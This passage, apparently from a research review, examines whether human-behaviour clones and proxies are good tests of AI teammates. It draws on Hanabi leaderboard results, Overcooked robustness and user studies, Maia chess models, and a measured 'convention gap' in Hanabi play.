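The entrants on the leaderboard have much less in common. For each number of players, an entrant plays 1,000 games with the hidden proxies, across every seating arrangement. In three-player games it sometimes controls two of the seats. The challenge then measures its cross-entropy loss on the secret human games. Entrants may learn from the small open dataset but not from the full one.

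The table gives the average team scores and the losses that Dizdarević and colleagues reported in 2025. AH2AC2 has a public leaderboard that other teams can join, so the ranking may have changed since.

| Agent | How it learned | Two players: score | Two players: loss | Three players: score | Three players: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | Own practice, with little reliance on conventions | 21.04 | 1.33 | – | – |
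| Best response | Practice with the small-data clone | 19.41 | 10.82 | 11.89 | 29.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | Practice with 144 saved versions of self-play agents | 14.01 | 3.52 | 11.55 | 5.97 |
| Other-play | Self-play that treats the card colours as interchangeable | 13.91 | 7.81 | 12.87 | 6.40 |
| Regularised clone | The proxies' recipe with 1,000 human games | 12.76 | 0.96 | 14.03 | 0.80 |
| Self-play | Practice with its own copies | 10.16 | 12.60 | 6.34 | 8.60 |
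| Small-data clone | Copying 1,000 human games | 2.12 | 0.86 | 3.31 | 0.70 |
| *Human proxies* | *Full dataset* | *22.76* | *0.54* | *20.86* | *0.62* |
| *Best response to a full-data clone* | *Full dataset* | *22.59* | *5.00* | *18.80* | *7.53* |

The two agents in italics are reference points, since they had access to all the recordings. The language model DeepSeek-R1 is missing because nobody measured its prediction loss. When given a description of the H-Group conventions, it had the highest three-player score of any entrant, 14.62, though over only 100 games.

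**Off-belief learning** tops the two-player table without any human data. Agents normally develop private codes because they learn during practice what their partners' moves tend to mean. Off-belief learning interrupts this process by training in rounds. In the first round, the agent treats all past moves as if someone had picked them at random, so it learns from a hint only which cards are red or which are 3s. It then learns the best way to play from there on. In the next round, a new agent interprets past moves as if they came from the previous round's agent, so it can infer that a partner who gives a hint about a card probably wants it played. The leaderboard entry is from the fourth round.

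Each round adds only meanings that follow from sensible play in the previous round. People seem to reach some of the same meanings, such as the beginner's rule that a hinted card is often playable. This would explain how an agent that never saw a human game could play well with proxies that imitate people.

Its prediction loss of 1.33 ranks third among the entrants. The small-data clone has the best prediction loss, 0.86, but a team score of only 2.12, with a median of zero. The best-response agent ranks second in team score and second to last in prediction.

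Dizdarević and colleagues do not calculate a correlation, but their figures are enough to work one out. A *rank correlation* is +1 if two measures put the agents in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Number the agents from best to worst on each measure and let d be the difference between an agent's two positions. For the seven two-player entrants the squares of these differences add up to 68, so

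ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [ n (n² − 1) ] = 1 − (6 × 68) / (7 × 48) ≈ −0.21

The result for the six three-player entrants is negative (−0.14), so there is no sign that better predictors tend to score higher.

There is not much evidence for the opposite either. With seven agents, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. The result also depends heavily on the small-data clone. Without it, the correlation becomes +0.26 for two players and +0.50 for three. Adding the two reference agents to the seven two-player entrants also makes the two-player correlation positive, at +0.17. The clone has the best predictions and the worst scores, which is a striking fact about clones, but the table can't establish a general rule.

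The entrants also differ in ways that affect prediction more than play. The clones have recurrent networks that carry the history of the game, while the self-play agent and the best response do not. The loss also penalises the overconfidence of agents trained for a high score. Overconfidence is only part of the explanation, though, because the available accuracies show much the same pattern. In two-player games the small-data clone ranks the human's move first 46% of the time, the regularised clone 40% and the best response 25%, which is the reverse of their order by team score.

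### A good teammate need not move like a human

The challenge tests whether an agent would make the same move as the person it replaces. A good teammate, however, has to understand what its partner means and make moves that the partner can understand, and in many positions several moves would work.

Suppose a partner holds the red 2, and the red 1 is already on the table. Most people in a group might hint "red", while an agent always hints "2". The team gets its point if the partner plays the card after either hint. But the agent's prediction is wrong whenever a person hints "red", and the loss is very large if the agent gave that hint almost no probability.

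A best response is especially likely to choose moves that few people would make, even if it predicts its partner's next move exactly. It can still score well as a teammate. The best response to the full-data clone has a two-player loss of 5.00, more than nine times that of the proxies, but its team score with them is within 0.2 points of the score they get with each other.

The clone has the reverse problem. In the prediction test, teacher forcing keeps its mistakes from affecting later positions, but in a real game they carry forward. Because it was trained on only 1,000 games, it soon reaches positions that its training data barely covers, and even a reliable partner cannot restore the lives it loses there.

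The clone is still useful as a training partner. It scores 2.12 with the proxies, while the best response trained with it scores 19.41. Evidently the clone's moves contain enough of the human conventions for another agent to learn from, even though the clone cannot get through a game by itself. Its prediction score was a better indicator of its value as a training partner than its team score.

The sweep and the leaderboard are therefore compatible. All agents in the sweep began as the same clone, so a large drop in accuracy was a sign that their conventions had changed. On the leaderboard, low accuracy can also come from harmless preferences or a different kind of network. No single accuracy could serve as a pass mark for both, because the λ = 0 agent in the sweep fails with human-like partners at 33% accuracy, while the best response on the leaderboard does well with them at 25%.

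All these team scores come from games with human proxies, so the leaderboard compares how well each agent predicts people with how well it plays with models of people. Some agents have more in common with the proxies than others. The regularised clone uses the same method as the proxies, and the best response to the full-data clone was trained with a model of the same recordings. Off-belief learning used no recordings, so its high score can't come from shared data, although it could still benefit if the proxies play more consistently than people.

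The leaderboard also measures how well the entrants predict human moves, but the case for proxies depends on how well the proxies predict them. Only the proxy has to play like a human to do its job. For a more direct test, researchers could take several proxies with different prediction losses, such as the agents from the sweep, and have each one rank the same entrants. They could then check whether the proxies that predict better come closer to the ranking that human partners produce.

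### Team scores that hide fragile play

An average team score can be a poor guide to how an agent copes with a partner. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, compare such scores with a set of edge-case tests in Overcooked. They do not measure prediction, but their results are relevant because researchers would usually judge a prediction score against a high team score with simulated partners.

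Each test puts an agent in an unusual situation where the right action would be obvious to a person:

- **Unusual states.** A finished soup is standing on a counter, for instance, or the agent is holding an object that it doesn't need. It should deliver the soup or put the object down.
- **Unusual partners.** The partner insists on delivering a soup and the agent is in the way, so the agent should move.
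- **Partners whose behaviour shows over time.** The partner stands still or acts at random, so the agent should notice and take over its work.

Knott and colleagues ran each test 50 times and recorded how often the agent succeeded. For comparison, they calculated each agent's average team score with 20 simulated partners. Ten of these partners were clones trained on separate recordings, and the other ten were hand-written planners, which list the jobs in the kitchen, choose one and walk towards it, with adjustable amounts of hesitation and error.

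The two measures often gave different results. Agents passed more of the tests when they began their practice games from situations in human recordings, but their average team scores stayed the same if they had trained with clones and fell if they had trained with planners.

Agents that practised with ten clones and ten planners had higher team scores than agents that practised with 20 clones, but did about equally well on the tests. Knott and colleagues suspect that the mixed group scored higher because the evaluation partners were the same mixture of clones and planners. Nearly all of the difference in team score came from one of the four kitchens, where a narrow passage lets only one cook through at a time.

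The best clone for each kitchen also went through the tests. On average, these clones passed 21% of the tests with unusual states, 45% of those with unusual partners, and 29% of those that seem to require memory. A planner at its most capable settings passed 86%, 95% and 75%.

The planner's last figure is odd because the planner has practically no memory. Scores on those tests probably depend more on general competence than on the ability to learn about a partner. The clones' results are easier to interpret. Each clone learned from only about 15 games, and situations like a forgotten soup on a counter are presumably rare in them. A prediction test on similar games would also contain few such situations, so a clone could score well on average while ignoring the soup, even though an unfamiliar AI teammate might often leave soups on counters.

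Passing the tests doesn't make a planner human-like. People sometimes hesitate and overlook things, so a proxy that never did would be as misleading as one that always did. To validate a proxy, researchers could give people the same tests and choose the proxy whose successes and failures best match theirs.

### Predicting the partner during play

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an Overcooked agent predicts its partner's movements during play. This avoids two limits of the Hanabi test. The agent predicts the other player's behavior, and it does so in situations the two reached together, which are the ones that count in the bound on team scores.

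Their agent, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), practises in many computer-generated kitchens with six self-play partners and with earlier, less skilled versions of each. During training it also learns to predict the kitchen one step later, given the game so far and its own next action. To do this well it has to anticipate the partner, because the partner's action changes the kitchen too. The researchers then forecast whether the partner will move up, down, left or right, or stay in place, by comparing its position in the predicted kitchen with its current position.

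Zhang and colleagues report that these forecasts are well above chance for AI partners and above chance for people. Each of the 73 participants played one game of 200 time steps with CECP and one with each of five rival agents. In CECP's games with people, team scores tended to be higher when the forecasts were more accurate.

This correlation is across games with a single type of agent, so it is not comparable with the leaderboard correlation. It may also reflect the skill of the human players. A skilled player takes direct routes, which makes their next step easier to predict, and delivers more soups with almost any partner. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that skilled partners are easier to predict. Their data could help test whether skill explains the correlation, because every participant also played with the five other agents. If accurate predictions still correlated with higher scores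 after controlling for each participant's scores with those agents, skill would be a less likely explanation.

"Above chance" is also a low standard for predicting movements. Cooks stay in place whenever they interact with something or turn to face a counter, so always guessing "stay" could beat a random guess among five options. The forecast covers where the partner will be, but not whether they will pick up an onion or a dish.

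When the agent was trained without the prediction task, its cross-play scores were clearly lower. This is better evidence that prediction helps as a training exercise, though part of the benefit could come from learning how kitchens work in general. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand the mechanism, and that the agent seems to track a partner's broad skill level more than specific intentions.

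One of their examples shows how even that could earn points. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the upper pot needs one more onion and the right pot needs two. CECP is holding an onion near the right pot. With a well-trained partner, it tends to drop the onion there, apparently counting on the partner to bring another. With a poorly trained partner, it more often carries the onion to the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. In all five standard kitchens, its choices depended on the partner's stage of training more than chance would explain. A person watching recordings might find either choice hard to predict without knowing which partner CECP had.

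## Players of different skill and different conventions

A prediction score for a whole test set is an average over moves, so it depends mostly on the players who made most of the moves. If regulars made 90% of the moves and newcomers, who read hints differently, made the other 10%, the score would mostly measure how well the simulated partner predicts regulars.

| Model | Accuracy, regulars | Accuracy, newcomers | Pooled accuracy | Average of the two groups |
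|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68% | 23% | 63.5% | 45.5% |
| B | 63% | 63% | 63.0% | 63.0% |

Model A has the best pooled accuracy even though it mispredicts three out of four moves by newcomers. Its pooled accuracy would still be 61.2% if it mispredicted all of them. Despite its respectable score, it would be a poor stand-in for newcomers when testing an agent meant to play with them.

Real recordings can be even more uneven. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) analyses a set of Hanabi games between people and AI agents. Two of the 228 participants played 53% of the cards that people played, while the median participant played only two games. A model could score well on such data by learning the habits of those two players.

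### Skill as a setting of the search

Hu, Wu and colleagues wanted their agent to practise with partners of varying skill, but their clone gave them only one. They made the others with the search rule in which λ decides how closely a program follows the clone:

1. Before each game, draw a λ for each player. It comes from one of four bell curves, centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the centre.
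2. Let the two players search with their own λ, always with the original clone as the anchor. The researchers generated 250,000 games this way, which took 500 graphics processors 42 hours.
3. Train a new clone on these games and tell it, as an extra input, which of the four curves the player's λ came from.

The result is a single network whose skill level is set by λ. In self-play it averages 21.81 points at λ = 10, 22.06 at λ = 5 and 22.66 at λ = 1. The final agent then practised with this network, which used a new λ in every game.

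Hu, Wu and colleagues describe the λ settings as running from average human players to exceptional ones, but they report no comparison with players of known skill, and the scores do not fit the description very well. The weakest setting scores about six points above the human games' average of 15.88 and within one point of the strongest setting. In their later tests with people, self-described beginners and experts differed by 14 points when they played with expert partners. Part of the six-point gap may come from pairing each setting with an identical copy of itself, but none of the settings resembles a weak player.

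Search only removes mistakes, so it can hardly produce players weaker than the original clone. As λ grows, the rule approaches that clone, which scores 19.72 when it always takes its top move. Players would have to sample their moves to score lower, and they would then make the mistakes of the site's average player, which may not resemble a beginner's.

Some indirect evidence supports λ as a measure of skill. In the chess experiments of Jacob and colleagues, a little search improved predictions more for players rated around 1900 than for those rated around 1100. To test the idea in Hanabi, researchers could group recorded players by their results in earlier games and find the λ that gives the lowest loss for each group. If λ measures skill, this value should fall steadily from the weakest group to the strongest.

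A single number, λ, may not be enough to capture differences in skill, though. Strong Hanabi players calculate better than weak ones and know more conventions. A player with λ = 1 calculates well but still reads hints like the average BoardGameArena player, because the anchor is the same at every setting. Hu, Wu and colleagues note that experts tend to play on other sites.

### Ratings in chess

Chess has a reliable rating for every player, which these Hanabi studies lack. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used these ratings to test predictions at each skill level. They trained nine clones, called Maia, on games from the website Lichess, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900. They also built nine test sets of 10,000 games each, in which both players came from the same band. They excluded from the test sets the first ten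 moves of each game, which players often memorize, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

Each Maia model predicts moves most accurately for players rated near the band it was trained on, and its accuracy falls as ratings move above or below that band. A proxy meant to represent a certain skill level should show this pattern, which would not appear in a model that had only learned to play good chess.

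The researchers ran the same test on weakened versions of conventional chess engines. They limited Stockfish, a leading chess program, to 15 different search depths. All 15 versions predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, and the strongest versions predicted best at almost every skill level. Versions of Leela, which learns through self-play, had roughly the same accuracy at every skill level. A program can therefore play at a beginner's strength without making the moves a beginner would make. This is a good reason to want evidence before treating λ as a measure of skill.

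Later models replace the nine clones with one network that takes ratings as an input. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained the most recent Maia model, Maia-3, on Lichess games with the ratings of both players. Most recorded games involve players of middling strength, so they resampled the games to give all skill levels equal weight. On a common test set of 884,049 positions, Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of moves. Its predecessor, Maia-2, predicts 52.0%, and the original models predict 51.6% when the one closest to the player's rating makes each prediction. The way Maia-3 handles skill explains only part of the improvement, because it also has a new architecture and, unlike the older models, receives the last seven positions.

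A breakdown in *Matilda* (2026) suggests how unevenly such an improvement can fall.

| Rating of the players | Maia-2 | Maia-3 | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 48.7% | 52.1% | 3.4 |
| 1500–1800 | 51.3% | 55.1% | 3.8 |
| 2100–2300 | 51.8% | 58.8% | 7.0 |
| 2500–2800 | 52.0% | 61.2% | 9.2 |
| Above 2800 | 48.5% | 58.0% | 9.5 |

The improvement is almost three times as large for the strongest players as for the weakest, so the size of any pooled improvement depends on the mix of players in the test set. The test games were slower than the games Maia-3 was trained on, which may have affected the results for some skill bands more than others.

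We can't tell from the table whether Maia-3 models weak players badly, because they may simply be harder to predict. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that an amateur will not always make the same move when a position comes up again. A fair comparison between groups therefore needs a reference for each group, such as a specialist model trained only on that group's games.

An average can hide differences between situations as well as differences between players. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compares Maia-3 with a model that also takes the players' remaining time as input. The new model leads by 1.34 percentage points overall but by 4.92 when time is critically short. Shuffling its clock information removed 4.3 of those 4.9 points. Maia-3 was never trained on such positions because its makers removed moves made in time trouble as too noisy.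 Most test sets also exclude these moves, so they would not reveal the weakness.

*Maia-2* (2024) adds a test set in which the two players have different ratings. The equivalent in Hanabi would be an expert paired with a beginner, where a clever hint may lose the team a life. The Maia results show that a model can capture how people play at a given level, but because chess is competitive, they don't show whether the model would correctly interpret a partner's moves.

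### Chess teammates and a clone of one player

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) adds some cooperation to chess by giving each strong program a weaker Maia model as a teammate. It compares Leela with three agents designed for such partnerships, measuring how much each strong player helps its own Maia and how much it tricks the opposing one. All three agents score higher than Leela on tricking, with the largest gap being 1.38 to −0.27, and higher on helping in five of six comparisons.

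This team chess setting is closer to Hanabi but still quite different, because an agent can win by confusing its opponents as well as by supporting its partner. Both kinds of success also depend on Maia making the mistakes that people of its rating would make. A high prediction score at the right rating is some evidence that it does, but an agent that leads the game into unusual positions could still find weaknesses in Maia that people don't have.

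Modelling one person at a time might avoid the problem of mixed groups, but in chess it has improved accuracy only slightly. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) adapted Maia-2 to individual players and tested each version on 20% of that player's games, which raised mean accuracy by 0.5%. The paper takes this partly as a sign that accuracy is a crude measure of style. Two players may agree on most moves, because the position largely dictates them, and differ on the few that make each player's style recognisable.

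*Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability* (Kantack, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes a Hanabi agent built on a model of a single player. The model scores every possible move with a weighted sum of twelve factors that intermediate players had suggested, such as the chance that the move plays a playable card, and picks the move with the highest score. The researchers adjusted the weights to fit 376 decisions by one of the authors, and the best version matched 64.2% of those decisions.

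The researchers measured that figure on the same 376 decisions they had used to fit the weights, so it isn't evidence of how well the weights predict moves in new games. It is therefore not comparable to the accuracies of the large Hanabi clones, although the numbers are similar. When the researchers later tried another fitting method, agreement on those decisions rose to 68%. With so few decisions, sampling error alone is at least 2.5 percentage points either way.

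They then trained a second agent to complement the model. As expected, it became the model's best partner, but with real people it had the same average score as the agent trained in self-play. Only two people, both very experienced, took part, and the researchers warn against generalising from them. In a larger comparison with 21 people, the laboratory's agent did better than three well-known self-play agents, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the human model and how much from the twelve readable factors.

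Players' descriptions of how they play can also be inaccurate. The researchers chose the model's starting weights to describe human decisions, but had to change them considerably before the model predicted the author's moves. A researcher who sorts players by the conventions they claim to use could have the same problem.

### Two hints under the H-Group conventions

The players in Dizdarević and colleagues' recordings follow the H-Group conventions, which the hanab.live community developed and published.

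Suppose the red, green and blue 1s are already on the table in a game of Hanabi, and a teammate says "1" and points to one of your cards. If you can see no other 1s, it could be any of twelve cards: two each of red, green and blue, which are now useless, and three each of yellow and purple, which are playable. If you relied only on the literal hint, playing the card would fail half the time. But one H-Group principle is to hint only cards that the team will eventually play. Under that principle, the card must be yellow or purple, so you can play it safely.

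You usually discard your oldest card that no hint has touched. If a teammate says "2" and points to only that card, the hint can mean "don't throw it away" under the conventions, since there are only two copies of each 2. If the hint points to a newer card, you are more likely to take it as a request to play that card.

The H-Group conventions for Hanabi are a graded collection of techniques, so skill and convention are hard to separate even among players on hanab.live. For example, someone who knows that a clue can mean "play this card" but not that it can mean "save this card" might play a saved 2 and lose a life. A model has to infer how many techniques a player knows, and it can fail for less advanced players while predicting the regulars well.

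### Two Hanabi populations

The two large clones were trained on games from populations with very different results. Two-player teams average 23.09 points in the hanab.live recordings and 15.88 in those from BoardGameArena. The clones have similar accuracies, but each accuracy measures how well a clone predicts moves from its own population. To judge whether either clone would do as a model of Hanabi players in general, we would also need its accuracy on the other population's games.

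| | Scored on BoardGameArena games | Scored on hanab.live games |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on BoardGameArena | 64% | Not reported |
| Trained on hanab.live | Not reported | 67% |

Neither paper gives the missing figures. They could be close to the others if most moves are obvious to anyone who knows the rules, such as playing a card that the player knows will fit. They could also be much lower, because two clones that each predict their own population's moves two-thirds of the time might still respond to the same "2" in opposite ways.

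Some of the difference in average score comes from the zero-score games missing from the hanab.live recordings, and newer data help explain why those games are missing. In February 2026, Fukushima and colleagues downloaded the 1,500 most recent standard two-player games from hanab.live, without selecting by player or result. Of the 1,055 completed games they could replay, 292 ended with the loss of the third life, so teams on hanab.live do lose games and the site keeps the records.

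After removing bots, Fukushima and colleagues had 425 games with an average score of 18.5. If teams had kept their points after losing, the average would have been 20.3, still well below 23.09, so lenient scoring probably doesn't fully explain the missing zeros. Someone probably filtered the larger dataset, perhaps by keeping only games that followed the H-Group conventions. Changes in who uses the site could also have contributed, since the newer games all come from one nine-day period.

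Known bot programs played in 457 of the 1,055 completed games (43%), and they follow conventions similar to the H-Group's. Fukushima and colleagues then removed the moves of another 29 suspicious accounts, for example pairs with identical timing. Dizdarević and colleagues do not mention screening for bots in their description of the data. Their recordings are older and may contain far fewer bots. But a program that follows written rules is easier to predict than a person, so if some "human" games came from bots, the clones' accuracy on real people could be lower than 67%.

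### A measure of what hints add

Fukushima and colleagues estimate how much players rely on more than the literal content of hints by calculating how risky each play would be without any conventions. They take every hand consistent with the hints received and the cards the player can see, weight each by the number of ways to deal it, and find the share in which the played card would not fit. This is the *literal failure probability*. For the "1" in the first example, it is 50%. The calculation is exact and covers the whole hand, so if other hints prove that a neighbouring card is the last unseen red 1, the played card cannot be a red 1.

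The *convention gap* compares these probabilities with what happened:

convention gap = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ − (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ

Here N is the number of cards played, pᵢ is the literal failure probability of play i, and yᵢ is 1 if the card failed and 0 if it fitted. If people played a hinted 1 like the one above in 100 games and five of those plays failed, the gap would be 45 percentage points.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

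- The shuffle is fair.
- The player uses only the record of the game, with no outside information such as a chat message.
- The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal response they produce. A partner who picks one of your cards at random and names its colour meets this condition.

When all three conditions hold, every deal that fits the record is equally likely. The literal calculation makes the same assumption, so its predictions are right on average. In 2.06 million simulated plays designed to meet the conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points. If the shuffle is fair and there is no outside information, a lasting gap is evidence that the partner's choices carried extra information.

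A partner who prefers to hint playable cards produces a positive gap even if the two players have never agreed on anything. A positive gap is therefore not evidence of a particular convention, and the measure's name is a little too specific. A larger gap also does not mean better play, since a cautious agent that plays only cards it is sure of has a gap of exactly zero and never loses a life.

The measurements come from three settings. The human pairs come from the hanab.live sample. The games between people and AI agents come from a 2017 study by Eger and colleagues, and only the people's plays count here. The AI pairs come from 4,900 games that Fukushima and colleagues simulated among seven agents with hand-written rules.

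| Setting | Cards played | Literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Convention gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Pairs of rule-based agents | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

People in human pairs play cards whose literal risk is quite high, and these plays nearly always succeed. On the same turns, the card with the lowest literal risk would have failed 15.6% of the time, almost three times as often as the card they chose.

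In human pairs, about two-thirds of plays used a card that exactly one hint had pointed to. These plays had a literal risk of 41.1% and failed 5.5% of the time. Another 5% of plays used a card that no hint had pointed to. Their literal risk was 68.5%, but only 22.3% failed. A player might play such a card when a hint about another card makes sense only if both are playable, though the data do not show the players' reasoning.

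These plays would barely affect a pooled accuracy. A team that scores 23 points plays roughly 24 cards, so only about one of its 66 turns is a play of this kind. A clone that mispredicted all of them would lose less than two percentage points of accuracy, even though they are one of the clearest signs of a shared convention.

The result for AI pairs reflects the particular agents tested more than AI in general. Four of the seven play only cards that are certain to fit, and 82% of all plays in this setting had no literal risk. Agents trained by off-belief learning behave differently. In self-play, the gap rises from 1.6 percentage points for the first round of training to 21.7 for the fifth. The first-round agent plays cards with a literal risk of 7.8% and fails 6.3% of the time, while the fifth-round agent accepts a risk of 24.1% and fails only 2.4% of the time. The fourth-round agent, which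 led the two-player table of the Hanabi challenge, has a gap of 19.9. It evidently infers a good deal from its partner's choices, although a gap close to the human one does not mean that it infers the same things people do.

The three settings differ in platform and players, so comparing their gaps is not a controlled test. Fukushima and colleagues also expect their hanab.live players to use conventions more than most people do, because the community publishes its system of conventions. A casual group might have a much smaller gap.

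### The same people with different partners

The human–AI games allow a better comparison because the study randomly assigned one of three AI partners to each game. *Outer* gives informative hints without accounting for what the person will do with them. *Intentional* chooses hints to prompt a particular action from the person. *Full* does this too, and also treats the hints it receives as signals to play or discard.

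| AI partner | Literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Convention gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

People took about the same literal risk with all three partners, but their plays failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. They seem to have kept treating hints as invitations to play even when their partner did not use them that way. Right after a hint from Outer, 31% of their plays failed, compared with about 8% after a hint from either of the others.

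The difference also appears within individuals. All 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to better players happening to get the better partner, though people may have learned something between games.

For cards without any hint, the pattern seen in human pairs reversed when people played with AI partners. Their plays of such cards failed 84.3% of the time, compared with a literal risk of 72.2%, the failure rate expected if the cards were random draws from the possibilities. One explanation is that they applied a rule that works among people to partners that had not learned it. Some of these plays may also have been desperate guesses.

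Researchers could use these figures to test a human proxy by pairing it with Full, Intentional and Outer and checking whether it fails about as often as people did with each. A proxy that failed 10% of the time with all three would fail too rarely with Outer, even if it perfectly predicted the moves in recorded games between people. The original participants were not hanab.live regulars, so researchers testing a proxy for that site's players would need new games with those players for comparison.

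### Splits by player and convention group

A convincing test of a proxy across subgroups would need players who are absent from its training data and, in at least one test, an entire convention group that is absent too. Fukushima and colleagues provide a small example of testing on new players. They modelled which card in the hand a person plays, starting with each card's literal risk and then adding how recently a hint had touched it. In human pairs, adding hint recency lowered the loss by 0.21 nats per play on new games and by 0.20 on new players. The habit of acting on recent hints thus extends to players outside the training data, at least on hanab.live.

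For a complete move predictor, the test could run as follows:

1. Remove bots and keep lost games.
2. Sort players by skill, using their results in earlier games. Final scores from the test games would not do, because they depend on the very moves the model has to predict.
3. Sort players by convention, using the site they play on and their responses to telling hints in earlier games, such as a "2" on the oldest card.
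4. Put every player entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Repeat the training with one convention group left out each time.
5. Report the loss for each combination of skill and convention, next to that of a specialist trained on the same amount of data from that group alone.

The specialist is the baseline here, as the full-data clone was for the Hanabi proxies. Subtracting the specialist's loss from the proxy's gives an excess loss for each group, which accounts for some groups being harder to predict than others. An excess near zero means the proxy predicts the group about as well as a model made for it, even if its accuracy is low. A large excess means the proxy predicts the group much worse than that model does, which a good average across groups would hide.

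Reporting the loss by turn would also help. If a proxy recognises unfamiliar conventions, its excess loss over the specialist should shrink as the game goes on. If the excess stays the same from the first hint to the last, the proxy is not adapting, and there is little reason to trust its scores with players from that group.

The precision of these accuracy estimates depends more on the number of players than on the number of moves. If accuracy varies between players with a standard deviation of eight percentage points, the mean accuracy for a group of 30 players has a standard error of about 1.5 points, no matter how many games each player has played.

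Filling one of the missing cells in the table of two populations would take little work. Dizdarević and colleagues have released 1,858 two-player games from hanab.live, and anyone with access to the BoardGameArena clone could score it on those games without training a new model or recruiting players. The reverse test needs the BoardGameArena recordings, which are not public.

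## Tests with real people

Experiments with people suggest that a human proxy can identify a clearly bad teammate but cannot reliably rank the good ones. Scores with the proxy can also be much higher than scores with people. In Hanabi, an agent trained with the BoardGameArena clone averaged 23.19 points with that clone but only 16.73 with 56 people.

Most of these experiments record team scores and opinions. Carroll and colleagues also checked how well their clones predicted the participants' moves, so their study comes closest to testing the whole argument linking move prediction to team scores.

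### One clone for training, another for testing

Carroll and colleagues trained their Overcooked clones on games between people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They dropped games that ended early and pairs that scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. For each kitchen, they trained five clones on each of the two sets of recordings, each from a different random starting point. They then chose one clone from each set by hand, one to train agents and one as the examiner, aiming for an examiner that scored slightly higher in self-play than the training clone.

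The researchers expected a clone to play worse than the people it copies, so they thought a somewhat stronger clone would be a more realistic test partner. They therefore chose the test partner by team score rather than by how well it predicted human moves. In three of the five kitchens, most of the clones scored about as well when paired with copies of themselves as average human players did. They scored much lower in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit, where passing onions across a counter helps.

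People later played with three agents. The *self-play agent* had practised with copies of itself. The *population agent* came from a group of three that practised with one another, while the training program regularly replaced the worst of them with an altered copy of the best. The *clone-trained agent* had learned a best response to the training clone. In most kitchens it practised first with copies of itself and then gradually switched to the clone, because agents that practised only with a competent clone tended to let the clone do all the work.

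In simulation, the self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves. When paired with the clone used for testing, they struggled to match the score of the training clone, which had only learned to copy people. The agent trained with the training clone did much better, though not quite as well as an agent trained with the test clone itself. Carroll and colleagues attribute this remaining gap to differences between the two clones.

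A test with a planning program shows how much those differences can matter. The program searched ahead for the best actions, using a clone to predict its partner's moves. It did well with the examiner when it used the examiner for those predictions. When it used the training clone instead, it often got stuck in a loop with the examiner and earned little or nothing for the rest of the game. To keep the search manageable, the researchers had made both clones always take their most likely action, so no random move could break the loop. They could run this test in only two kitchens, but it shows that two clones made by the same method from the same pool of players aren't necessarily interchangeable.

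### The same agents with 60 people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk and assigned each to one of the three agents. Everyone played all five kitchens in the same order, for 400 time steps each. The clone-trained agent had the highest average score in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. In some kitchens, people scored significantly higher with it than pairs of people did.

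The agents differed significantly overall (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01). After a correction for multiple comparisons, the clone-trained agent did better than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). These p-values are probably a little too low, because the test counted each game as a separate observation, although games by the same person tend to be alike. Each person met only one agent, so a test that counted people would have at most 57 error degrees of freedom (60 people minus three groups), not 224.

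The result also depends on which games the researchers kept. Of the 41 games they removed as uncooperative, 15 were with the population agent, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with the clone-trained agent, so no single agent accounted for most of the removals. With those games included, the clone-trained agent's lead over the population agent was still significant, but its lead over the self-play agent was not quite (p = 0.06). The paper reports p < 0.01 for the overall test, but the test's F value, F(2,250) = 4.10, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.018.

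These games should arguably count, because many people would also test the limits of a new AI teammate. The clones learned from games between two people who were trying to score, so they would not reproduce this behaviour even if they predicted held-out games of the same kind very well.

The agents in the user study differed slightly from those in the published simulations. After the study, the researchers improved the training settings and updated the simulation results, but did not repeat the study with people. This change may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results.

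### How well the clones predicted the participants

Carroll and colleagues found that both clones predicted the participants fairly well in games with the AI agents, which are the situations an examiner has to handle, while the self-play and population agents predicted them poorly. They report the losses and accuracies only in charts. They also report that the training clone predicted real people much less well than it predicted the examiner, which is consistent with the clone-trained agent's smaller advantage in the user study.

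Their explanation is that an agent plays as if its partner were like the ones it trained with, so the self-play agent acts on a bad model of people and the clone-trained agent acts on a better one. The results fit this explanation, but there were only three agents, and many other differences between them could explain the scores.

The prediction scores also combine the games with all three agents. If the examiner predicted people well when they played with the clone-trained agent but badly with the self-play agent, its comparison of the two agents could be wrong even though its average score was good. Carroll and colleagues could check for such a difference by calculating a separate loss for each agent from the data they already have.

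A fair average could hide such a difference because people adapt. In the most cramped kitchen, the self-play and population agents always carried soup to the serving area by the same route, even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to keep clear. In the ring-shaped kitchen, these agents usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. The clones have no memory, so they would keep getting in the way.

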